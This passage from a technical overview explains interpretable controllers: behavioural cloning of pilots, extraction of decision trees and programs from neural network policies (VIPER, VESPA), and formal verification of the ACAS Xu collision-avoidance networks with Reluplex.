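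Small mistakes matter so much because each one can lead to the next. Suppose a flight has $T$ decision steps, and at each step the clone picks a wrong action with probability at most $e$, as long as it is in a situation of the kind the pilot recorded. Let every step spent off course cost one point. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the aircraft somewhere the log doesn't cover, and it never recovers. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e$, and it then spoils the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

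$\text{expected loss} \le e\,[\,T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\,] = e\,\dfrac{T(T+1)}{2} \le e\,T^2.$

With an error rate $e$ of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is at most about 5 points over $T = 100$ steps and about 20 over 200, so doubling the length of the flight quadruples the bound. If the clone could undo each mistake within a step, the loss would be about $eT$, or 0.1 and 0.2 points. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a study page on imitation learning, credits the quadratic bound to Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work. It adds that retraining on the learner's own mistakes, which the next section describes, reduces the growth to $eT$.

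The bound describes the worst case. The take-off rule, for example, corrects some of its own errors because it pulls back again if the nose drops. But the derivation shows why a low error rate on the pilot's log is poor evidence that an autopilot will fly well. The log contains the situations the pilot got into, and the autopilot will get into others. The controls also interact. Camacho and Brazdil tuned each tree on recorded data and acknowledge that this did not guarantee how the trees would behave together in flight.

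### Learning goals separately from actions

The 1992 trees mapped situations directly to actions and contained no goals. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft has to climb, and can use the throttle or the elevator to do it. A clone that has only learned "in this situation, pull the stick" has no goal to help it choose an action in a new situation.

Bain and Sammut therefore had the computer learn two sets of rules from the same flights. The effects rules record what the controls do, such as how fast the nose rises at a given elevator setting. The goals rules give the nose angle to aim for at each point in the flight. At every step, the program compares the goal with the current angle, works out how fast the nose should move, and looks up the elevator setting that comes closest to producing that rate. One set of goals for take-off keeps the nose level for the first 4,000 feet or so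 of travel, sets the steepest angle once the aircraft is about 68 feet up, and reduces the angle in two steps as the aircraft nears a height of 2,000 feet. A pilot would describe a take-off much more like this than as a list of stick positions.

The take-off program shrank to 65 lines and needed one recorded flight instead of 30. The landing program shrank to 680 lines and needed five flights instead of 30, but it only managed a reasonable approach to the runway and did not yet land as well as the original.

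Some other repairs needed more human input. Stirling had an expert rate how strongly each control affected each goal. A program then generated plans for every combination of errors and failed controls, and induction compressed the plans into rules. The resulting controllers were smoother and tolerated failures, but they relied much more on the expert. Shiraz let trainers pause the autopilot and either write a correcting rule or take over and fly. The trainers wrote rules for most of the flight, though some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts, especially landing.

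In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) successfully applied the separation in a realistic simulator with turbulence, then reused what the program had learned to fly a path with new manoeuvres. According to the University of New South Wales page *Andrew Isaac (PhD 2009)*, the program learned the goals using decision trees, and the settings for PID controllers using a second kind of tree with linear formulas at its ends. PID controllers are standard feedback formulas that turn the gap between a desired and a measured value into a command. Control engineers already know how to analyse them, so such a program is easier to examine than thousands of if-statements.

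A year later, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, reduced steering to two rules. The aircraft banks further left the further left the target lies, and raises its nose more the higher the target lies. The task was to fly a circuit around an airfield in a simulated PC-9 training aircraft, passing through eight "windows" in the sky, each 200 feet across. The program also learned a simple model of how the aircraft responds and used it to choose the stick movements.

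Statements like these specify which way to turn but not by how much. Šuc and colleagues generated 50 sets of numbers that fitted the statements and a few common-sense conditions, and flew each resulting autopilot. Twenty-seven succeeded completely or partly. A partial success meant landing after flying through at least five windows and missing the others by less than 100 feet. The other 23 failed, although the same readable strategy described them. Someone who approved the strategy without checking the numbers would have had little better than an even chance of approving a working autopilot.

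They then took ten of the fully successful autopilots and made the task harder. All ten completed the circuit at least partly in turbulence. Eight did so on a changed route, which included a climbing right turn that no pilot had shown them. One of the simplest programs used just two formulas for steering,

$\text{roll} = -1.8\,a, \qquad \text{pitch} = -1.0\,g + 0.02\,(\text{flaps} - 20),$

where $a$ and $g$ are the angles to the target, sideways and vertically. The minus signs come from measuring the aircraft's angles and the target's angles in opposite directions. This program also flew the changed route and coped with turbulence, and it still did well with considerably larger coefficients.

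The new rules are much simpler, but people had to choose which quantities the rules would describe, and the rule for airspeed still depended on positions along the original route. The researchers judged for themselves that the new rules were easier to understand, and did not ask other people to study them and predict what the aircraft would do.

### A table that people can read

Sammut and Michie had already built a much smaller controller for a satellite. According to UNSW's *Satellite Attitude Control*, Westinghouse commissioned the work for an industrial space facility that was later cancelled because of NASA's budget problems. *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft* (Sammut and Michie, 1991) describes the task, which was to keep the satellite pointing in the right direction by firing thrusters. The client gave them a simulator without its source code, so they couldn't look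 up the equations of motion.

Sammut and Michie wrote the satellite controller by hand rather than inducing it from a log. They adapted the form of a short pole-balancing rule, which checks speeds and angles in turn and summarises what a trial-and-error algorithm called BOXES had learned. The first version fired one thruster at a time, took 8,700 seconds to steady the satellite and used 11.2 units of propellant. Treating the three axes separately cut this to 4,090 seconds and 7.68 units. Adding gentler thrusts and periods of no thrust raised the time to 5,290 seconds but cut propellant use to 1.66 units. The work took less than two days.

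The final controller has a table of 15 cells for each axis. This is the one for yaw, the satellite's turn to one side or the other:

| | Turning fast, negative | Turning, negative | Nearly still | Turning, positive | Turning fast, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle too positive | ¼ thrust | none | −¼ | −½ | −full |
| Angle acceptable | ½ thrust | none | none | none | −½ |
| Angle too negative | full thrust | ½ | ¼ | none | −¼ |

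In the top row, the satellite points too far to the positive side. If it is nearly still, the thruster pushes it back. If it is already turning back, the thruster does nothing, and if it is turning back too fast, the thruster brakes it. In this table, unlike Thompson's chess table, the order of the rows and columns makes the reasons for these actions visible. The table has only fifteen cells, so it also fits easily inside Michie's human window.

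The evidence that it works is weaker. The client told Sammut and Michie that their rules slightly outperformed its own controller, which its engineers had designed with full knowledge of the equations. But every run they report started from the same position, 10 degrees off on each axis and turning at the same speed, though the simulated air drag and the satellite's inertia varied during a run. Nobody proved that the table would recover the satellite from other positions.

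### Choosing who lands the Shuttle

A set of rules for the Space Shuttle dealt with a simpler question, whether the automatic system or the crew should land the craft. *Space Shuttle Autolanding Domain* (1988), a note that accompanies the data, relays Michie's report that Roger Burke's autolander design team at NASA used RuleMaster, a rule-induction program, to produce understandable rules. The data consist of 15 examples, nine for automatic landing and six for manual. Each example describes up to six conditions, which are whether the craft is stable, the size and sign of its error, the direction and strength of the wind, and visibility. Many leave some conditions open, so one example covers several situations.

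People can check every case, because the six conditions have only 256 possible combinations. R Documentation's *Space Shuttle Autolander Problem* describes a version of the data that lists them all with the decision for each, and an engineer could go through the list in an afternoon. Errors don't build up as they do for an autopilot, because the rules make one choice and don't steer, so $T$ is 1 in the formula above. Checking the list would not show whether six conditions are enough to make the choice, or whether "medium" wind means the same to the engineers and the crew. The note records that the team generated rules, but not that any Shuttle crew used them.

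### Factories, and practice in 2026

The documented case from a working plant is the nuclear fuel factory described earlier, where induced rules raised the yield of pellets. Sammut describes how the researcher, Leech, derived these rules in 1986. Leech first induced which measurements went with a high yield, and found that only three of seven mattered. He then induced which of the plant's eleven control settings would produce good values of those three. The flying programs later adopted the same separation of goals from actions, but Leech learned from the plant's records rather than from a skilled operator's movements.

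UNSW's *Behavioural Cloning* also lists control systems for container cranes and manufacturing lines. The work Sammut describes in these areas was done in simulation. Urbančič and Bratko cloned volunteers who had trained on a crane simulator. Kerr and Kibira cloned a scheduler who assigned workers on a telephone production line, using examples from 200 shifts, and tested the clone on 25 simulated shifts. The clone achieved higher output than a conventional optimising scheduler and did at least as well as the person it had learned from.

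Behavioural cloning is still used, now mostly with neural networks instead of decision trees. *Behavioral Cloning Breaks in Predictable Ways (and What Helps)* (2026), a short set of experiments, finds that small errors still build up and push the learner into situations it has never seen. Bigger networks fit the demonstrations better, and predicting several actions at a time makes short stretches more consistent, but neither solves the problem. The experiments also show that when demonstrators do the same task in different ways, a network trained to minimise its average error tends to blend their actions into a path none of them would take. The 1992 team had avoided this by building a separate autopilot from each of its three pilots' logs.

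## Decision trees and programs extracted from trained neural networks

Behavioural clones fail when they drift into situations the pilot never recorded, and nobody can go back and ask the pilot about each one. A trained neural network is more convenient to copy because engineers can run it on any situation, as often as they like, to get an action. They can therefore train a network by trial and error, then fit a decision tree or a short program to its actions, a method called extraction or distillation.

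Researchers trained a network first and then extracted a tree from it because trees were hard to train directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried direct training on cart-pole, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, whereas a tree copied from a network scored the full 200.

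### The VIPER algorithm

Bastani and colleagues called their extraction algorithm VIPER. It extends an older one, DAgger (dataset aggregation), which repeatedly runs the learner and retrains it on the data from all the runs so far, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes. The learner's own mistakes determine which situations enter the data, and the network supplies an action for each. VIPER works as follows:

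1. Run the network several times, recording every state it reaches and its action there.
2. Weight each record by how costly a mistake would be in that state, and draw a training set in proportion to the weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree. For each state it reaches, compute the network's action and add the pair to the records.
5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

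DAgger does the same without the weights. To calculate them, VIPER uses the network's estimates of future reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards, and $V(s)$ the total for following the network from the start. The weight is

$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$

the difference between the network's choice and the worst available action.

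Suppose the tank from the first section has a steady inflow of 6, a closed drain and 100 seconds to go. The program earns one point for each second without an overflow and loses one point for each second it drains a tank that is less than half full. An overflow ends the run. At a reading of 40, the network keeps the drain closed and earns 100 points by the end of the run. Opening the drain would earn 99, so the weight is 1. At a reading of 89, the network opens the drain and again earns 100. If the drain stayed closed, the level would rise to 95 and then overflow at the next reading of 101, earning only one point, so the weight is 99.

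Suppose the records contain 99 readings of 40 and one of 89. A tree that always outputs "closed" matches the network on 99% of them but lets the tank overflow. After weighting, the reading of 89 makes up about half of the training set, so the algorithm has to add a test that separates the two cases.

The weights also improve the theoretical guarantee. DAgger's guarantee that losses grow in proportion to the length of the run $T$, rather than $T^2$, assumes that a single mistake loses only a limited amount of reward, as Bastani and colleagues point out. If one mistake can forfeit all later reward, the bound on losses grows with $T^2$. With the weights, the bound stays proportional to $T$ as long as the learner is accurate in the critical states. The proof needs a kind of training that decision trees don't allow, so the evidence for trees is experimental. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed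 a tree of 769 nodes (including both tests and final actions) for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967.

### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the ball moves in the Atari game, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree never misses the ball. Instead, they checked how far the sensor readings at a single step can shift before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within the one-hour limit.

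"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" uses a toy version of Pong for a proof about whole games. A ball bounces around a box, and the paddle guards the bottom edge. VIPER extracted a tree of 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree gives one action for each region of states, so the closed loop is a set of simple linear formulas. The goal was to prove that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. If this is true, the ball will keep returning and the game will never end.

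Bastani and colleagues checked the claim with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and found a case that violates it. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the extraction had introduced the fault. They add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

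One repair added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The other made the paddle one unit longer, which changes the plant but not the program. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

On cart-pole, a tree with a single test and two actions scored perfectly. Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a simplified linear model of the physics. The team could not prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright, because neither the tree nor the network was stable. The reward had only required the pole not to fall. They had to replace the teacher with a controller from classical control theory, and then used a certificate to prove that the new tree makes the pole settle when it starts in a small region around the upright position.

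### VESPA and the two-hundredth step

Checking only ten steps can miss failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, they found starting positions from which the pole fell too far or the cart left its track before step 200. One of these trees had passed the ten-step check and scored at least 490 out of 500 on average. It failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so an engineer who ran a thousand trials would almost certainly have missed the problem.

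VESPA checks a tree by following whole ranges of states instead of single states. Suppose the tank's level is between 86 and 92 and the program's learned threshold is 90. The threshold splits the range in two, and the program commands "closed" for the lower part and "open" for the upper. VESPA then uses the model to compute a new range for each part, and these may be split again at the next reading. For cart-pole, the ranges are four-dimensional boxes, and VESPA rounds each new box outwards. This rounding means that a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but VESPA may also report a safe tree as "unsafe".

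When a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back through the actions that led there, ten steps for cart-pole. It then retrains the tree, starting half of the practice runs from these dangerous states, and checks it again. König and colleagues applied this to trees they had trained directly by trial and error, without a network to copy. Training trees this way had become practical since 2018.

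The average number of provably safe steps for the cart-pole trees rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No tree reached 200 provably safe steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. In a second task, a car had to rock its way out of a valley within 200 steps. None of the original policies was safe, but in 53 of 60 runs VESPA produced a policy that was proved safe from every starting position.

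Much of this gain came from repeated retraining and checking, with or without the counterexamples. A control version that retrained only from ordinary starting positions reached 85.2 steps on cart-pole and produced full proofs in 46 of 60 runs on the valley task. The memory limit stopped VESPA more often than the control, so the cart-pole figures may understate VESPA's advantage. As safety improved on cart-pole, VESPA's average score fell from 496 to 423, probably because the practice runs ended at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps.

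### If the network stays in control

All these proofs are about a tree, so they apply to the plant only if the tree is the program that controls it. Many researchers extract a tree to explain a network and leave the network in control. They then need to know how often the two agree, which is usually measured by fidelity, the share of tested states in which both give the same action.

A safety proof for an extracted tree may not hold for the network, even when the tree's fidelity is high. Suppose engineers prove the tank safe under a tree with a threshold of 88, but install a network that agrees with the tree at every whole-number reading except 89, where the network keeps the drain closed. The two agree on 100 of 101 readings, a fidelity of 99%, but the tank still overflows at full inflow from a starting level of 5.

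Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied groups of five to seven simulated drones whose neural networks exchange messages and steer them around a grid. They fitted a decision tree to each network and used PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, to calculate that drones steered by the trees would collide in 0.3% of runs, below the paper's 1% limit. The trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Over a run of 200 steps, the remaining 2.1% comes to about four disagreements per drone, and the agreement rate does not rule out that one of them causes a collision.

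They therefore simulated the networks too, and the results came within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated ones. This is useful evidence, but the case for the networks still rests on testing in simulation. The figures for the trees also depend partly on recorded behaviour, because the calculation models neighbouring drones statistically from 1,000 runs. Using the trees themselves to fly the drones would at least remove any doubt about how faithfully the trees reproduce the networks.

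Fidelity is also a poor guide to how well a tree performs. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with the largest prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and turns in at the door. A policy of always going left matches the network everywhere except at the door, but wins nothing. A policy of always going right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but wins nearly as much. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found both effects in Atari games. A set of formulas with 82.9% fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with 54.7% fidelity played Road Runner better than the network it was extracted from.

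*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree only as a stand-in for the network and bases its explanations of the agent's behaviour on that tree. The risk of a misleading explanation is greatest when the tree and the network give the same action but depend on different sensors. An operator who is told that the drain opened because the level was high will expect it to close when the level drops, but the network may have been responding to something else.

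*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reports that decision trees are the most common stand-in for a trained network, used in 17 of 34 works. The survey includes VIPER among these, although Bastani and colleagues proved their results for trees that run without the network. The same tree can be used to explain the network or to replace it, so an assessor has to ask whether the engineers will install the tree or the network.

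### How large the trees get

Running the tree settles the question of fidelity, but the tree may be too big to read. Its size grows quickly with the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Comparison with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | same score, 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | same score, 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | same score, 21 |
| Drones on a grid | about 3,600 per drone | same action 97.9% of the time |
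| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 against 4,189 |

Quinlan's tree, which a chess master could not understand, had 177 nodes, and Michie described trees of 40 to 50 nodes as opaque. By that standard, people can read the cart-pole tree and perhaps the one for toy Pong. The Atari tree is far too large to understand as a whole, but a person can still trace a single decision through it, which takes about nine tests if the tree is evenly balanced. That is enough for an operator to find out why the paddle just moved, but not for an assessor to find out how it will behave in general.

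An assessor may have a proof about a tree that is too large for anyone to read, because verification remains practical for much larger trees than reading does. Bastani and colleagues checked each state of the 769-node tree in seconds, and the 7,967-node tree from DAgger took only 36 to 40 seconds.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) estimated how hard policies are to read without using human readers. They used the time a computer takes to produce one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's length in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They extracted about 40,000 policies from networks, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. They then rewrote the best ones as plain Python with every operation spelled out, because in their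 original form policies of the same type gave nearly the same measurements whatever their size.

Trees took less time than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but small networks were sometimes shorter. The best compromise between score and simplicity was a tree for Pong and a small network for a lunar-landing game. None of the extracted policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input values, compared with 20 for Pong.

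These measures leave out much of what makes a program hard to understand. A processor multiplies by 22.592 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but a person finds the multiplication harder. The measures also ignore whether variables have meaningful names. The trees that Qian and Zhao extracted contain tests such as whether "Feature 12" is at most 14173.283, where Feature 12 is a number that a network computes from the screen image. A reader can carry out that test but can't tell what it means for the game. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they agree with earlier studies of human readers, but ran no new tests with people.

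### Pruning an extracted tree

Some extracted trees are larger than they need to be. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves (the nodes that end in an action) and pruned them in steps, measuring the score after each step. Their cart-pole tree kept its performance with only six leaves. For harder tasks, even the full tree was too small to match its teacher network. It scored 5,023 on half-cheetah against the network's 8,898, and 1,815 on a walking robot against 3,917. A tree that approximates its teacher badly also performs badly, which *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) gives as a reason to learn trees directly.

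Ringer and Tokic's most successful method first removes the branches the program uses least. They recognise that a rarely used branch can be crucial, so they restore any whose removal lowers the average score too much. This guards against common failures but not very rare ones. If a branch prevents a fall from 12 starting positions in 100 million, the average score will hardly change without it. The team that pruned autopilots in 1992 ran the same risk. A safer procedure would repeat both the test and the proof after each cut.

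### Searching a small programming language

Decision trees get large partly because each test compares one measurement with one number. Whether a paddle should move left, for example, depends on the ball's position and speed together. A tree has to approximate that combination with a series of separate tests, while a program that can do arithmetic can express it in one line.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs instead of trees. Their language has arithmetic, if-statements, and operations that look up or sum recent sensor readings. An engineer narrows the search with a sketch, which is a program with parts left blank. For a simulated racing car, the sketch described a program that switches between PID controllers, but left the switching conditions and all the numbers open.

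The search starts from a network that already drives well. It tries programs similar to the current one, fits their numerical parameters, and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. Periodically, the program drives a lap, and the algorithm adds the situations it encountered, along with the network's actions in them, to the data used for this comparison. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the method as imitation learning through DAgger. Without these added situations, or without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race.

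This is the program it found for the accelerator, rearranged slightly:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - engine speed)
             + 0.01  * (sum of the last five such gaps)
             + 48.79 * (previous engine speed - engine speed)
```

The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is in the middle of the track, and the rest is a standard PID formula.

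The readable program was slower than the network. It took 61.6 seconds a lap on the easier track against the network's 54.3, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one against 1 minute 50. But it handled missing sensor readings and unfamiliar tracks much better. When Verma and colleagues randomly blocked, half of the time, readings from the two sensors the program depends on, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and the program after 1,976. The program also finished every run on four tracks not used in training, while the network always crashed. The program's simple form may have kept it from overfitting to one track, though its lower speed also left more room for error.

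Verma and colleagues also proved two properties of the accelerator program. If the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For normal sensor readings, the command stays between about −55 and 53. They admit that this range is not very useful, because the simulator cuts commands off at fixed limits. Both properties concern individual steps, and neither shows that the car stays on the track.

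### Policies written by language models

By 2025, language models could write such programs without a special-purpose language or a network to imitate. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model that accepts images identifies where each program fails from its behaviour and proposes changes, and an evolutionary search selects among the revised programs. On two standard control tasks, the programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

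Choosing good numerical parameters for a program is harder for a language model than choosing a good structure, and the two-rule autopilots of 2004 depended heavily on their parameters. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports that earlier methods used the program search to choose the parameters too, which was inefficient and often gave poor results. Its method adds a separate numerical search for each program.

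*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way for robots. A language model writes formulas for useful quantities, and a random search fits the numbers that turn those quantities into motor commands. For Atari games, the language model writes the whole program, then revises it using a record of how the program played.

The changes are often easy to understand. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later, which takes one line of arithmetic but many tests in a decision tree. It also made the paddle follow the target more closely. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21.

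Revised programs were often worse than earlier ones. None crashed, but in 72% of the 360 Atari games the program scored below the best one so far in its run, and in 28% it scored more than a quarter lower than in the game before. Ahmed and colleagues therefore keep the best program separately. Choosing it by its score in a single game depends heavily on luck, and even a program that scores +18 lets three balls past the paddle. A solver like the one that found the fault in toy Pong might show when the paddle misses, but it would need a model of how the game moves the ball.

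## Aircraft collision avoidance: from table to neural network to proof

Researchers could prove properties of the extracted policies in the previous section because a tree had replaced the network. For aircraft collision avoidance, researchers computed a table, trained neural networks to replace it, and then had to prove properties of the networks themselves.

### From written rules to computed scores

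*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) used on today's large airliners. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If this projection shows them soon passing too close, TCAS calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take its own aircraft, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then issues the gentlest advisory in that direction that keeps them far enough apart.

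TCAS is a large set of hand-written if-then rules. Each rule is readable, but changing one can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. This became a problem as traffic grew and TCAS produced more nuisance alerts.

Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), derives its advisories by optimisation. Engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out a score for every advisory in every encounter. Let $s$ be the current encounter (distance, angles, speeds and so on) and $a$ an advisory. In its basic form, the score is

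$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the current step, which is very high for a collision and low for disturbing the pilot. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the encounter develops into $s'$, and the last term is the score from then on if the best advisory is always chosen. The computer can work backwards from the end of the encounter, as Thompson's program worked backwards from finished chess positions, but with chance in place of an opponent. The system then chooses the advisory with the lowest score, or the highest in versions that count benefits instead of costs.

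Suppose the system uses invented penalties of 10,000 points for a collision, 1 for a weak turn and 3 for a strong turn. Flying straight carries a 0.1% risk of collision, a weak left turn 0.02% and a strong left turn 0.01%. The expected penalties are 10 for flying straight, 2 + 1 = 3 for the weak turn and 1 + 3 = 4 for the strong turn, so the system advises a weak left turn. If the risk of flying straight were only 0.005%, its expected penalty would be 0.5, lower than the penalty for any turn, and the system would not alert the pilot.

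As with the tank's look-up table, every extra input multiplies the number of entries. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table for unmanned aircraft by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory.

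### Four systems with similar names

ACAS Xa is for large aircraft and gives vertical advisories, like TCAS. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and gives horizontal advisories as well. Both have official standards. Most of the research on neural networks uses an early prototype of ACAS Xu or two open-source simplifications, HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical). A proof about one of these systems does not carry over to the others.

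| System | What it is | Advisories | Speeds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | the standardised system | horizontal and vertical | up to 600 knots, about 1,000 feet per second |
| ACAS Xu prototype | an early version with 45 networks | 5 horizontal | up to 1,200 feet per second |
| HCAS | an open-source simplification with 40 networks | 5 horizontal | both aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second |
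| VCAS | an open-source simplification with 9 networks | 9 vertical | climbing or descending at up to 100 feet per second |

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype's networks. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

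The engineers used five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through 300 ReLU units in six layers, and outputs five scores. Each network has about 13,000 weights and constants, stored in four bytes apiece, so all 45 networks need about 2.4 megabytes.

Training brings the network's scores close to the table's, but the pilot receives only the advisory with the best score. If the table scores a weak left turn at 3.0 and a strong one at 3.1, an error of less than 0.1 in each score can reverse their order. A network can therefore have very small errors on average and still give different advice from the table wherever two advisories are nearly tied.

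Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot rule out faults in a neural network, because the network accepts a continuous range of inputs and can go wrong between any two tested points.

### How Reluplex works

Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 hidden units. The obvious method splits each ReLU unit into two cases, active (passing its sum along) and inactive (outputting zero). Each combination of cases leaves linear equations that the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly, but 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

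Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids most of these splits. The engineer writes down the network's equations, the range of inputs, and the negation of the desired property. Reluplex then searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any it finds are a counterexample, and if it shows that none exist, it has proved the property.

The example that Katz and colleagues work through has one input $x$, two units and one output $y$. For each unit, $b$ is the sum going in and $f$ the value coming out:

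$b_1 = x, \quad b_2 = -x, \quad f_1 = \max(0, b_1), \quad f_2 = \max(0, b_2), \quad y = f_1 + f_2.$

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the property to check is that $y$ stays below 0.5. Reluplex looks for a case where $y$ is between 0.5 and 1. It sets everything to zero, then repairs one broken condition at a time:

| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
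| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $y = f_1 + f_2$ |
| Raise $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $f_1 = \max(0, b_1)$ |
| Raise $b_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_1 = x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_2 = -x$ |
| Lower $b_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The input 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex found it without splitting either unit. The third row shows the main idea, which is to let a unit's output temporarily not match its input.

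Repairs alone are not always enough. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1 instead, and ask whether $y$ can reach 1.5. Each unit can output up to 1, so simple bounds only show that $y$ is at most 2. But raising one unit's output forces the other's to zero, so the repairs repeat without reaching a solution. Reluplex splits a unit after it has tried to repair it five times. If the first unit is active, $x$ is at least 0, which makes the second unit output zero, so $y = x$ and is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. This proves that $y$ cannot reach 1.5. One split was enough because it also settled whether the second unit was active. In the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

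### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the prototype. One requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 minutes each on average. Another concerns an aircraft that is well separated vertically from the intruder and has just received "weak left". The network should either repeat "weak left" or change to "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The table gave different advice for that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

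Most properties apply to one network, but four apply to many, which gave 171 property-network pairs to check. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The slowest property took more than four and a half days of computing time for the 41 networks on which Reluplex reached a result.

Thirty-five of the 36 refutations came from one property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The networks violated it because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the counterexamples showed that the property was badly chosen.

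### Speed and coverage in 2026

The same networks are now a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of network and property, including the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools settled every combination within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the ones on which Reluplex had run out of time. They agreed that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

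Modern tools also handle much larger networks. The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, some with networks of more than 100 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It settled only 38 of the 60 problems in a set of image classifiers chosen to include difficult cases.

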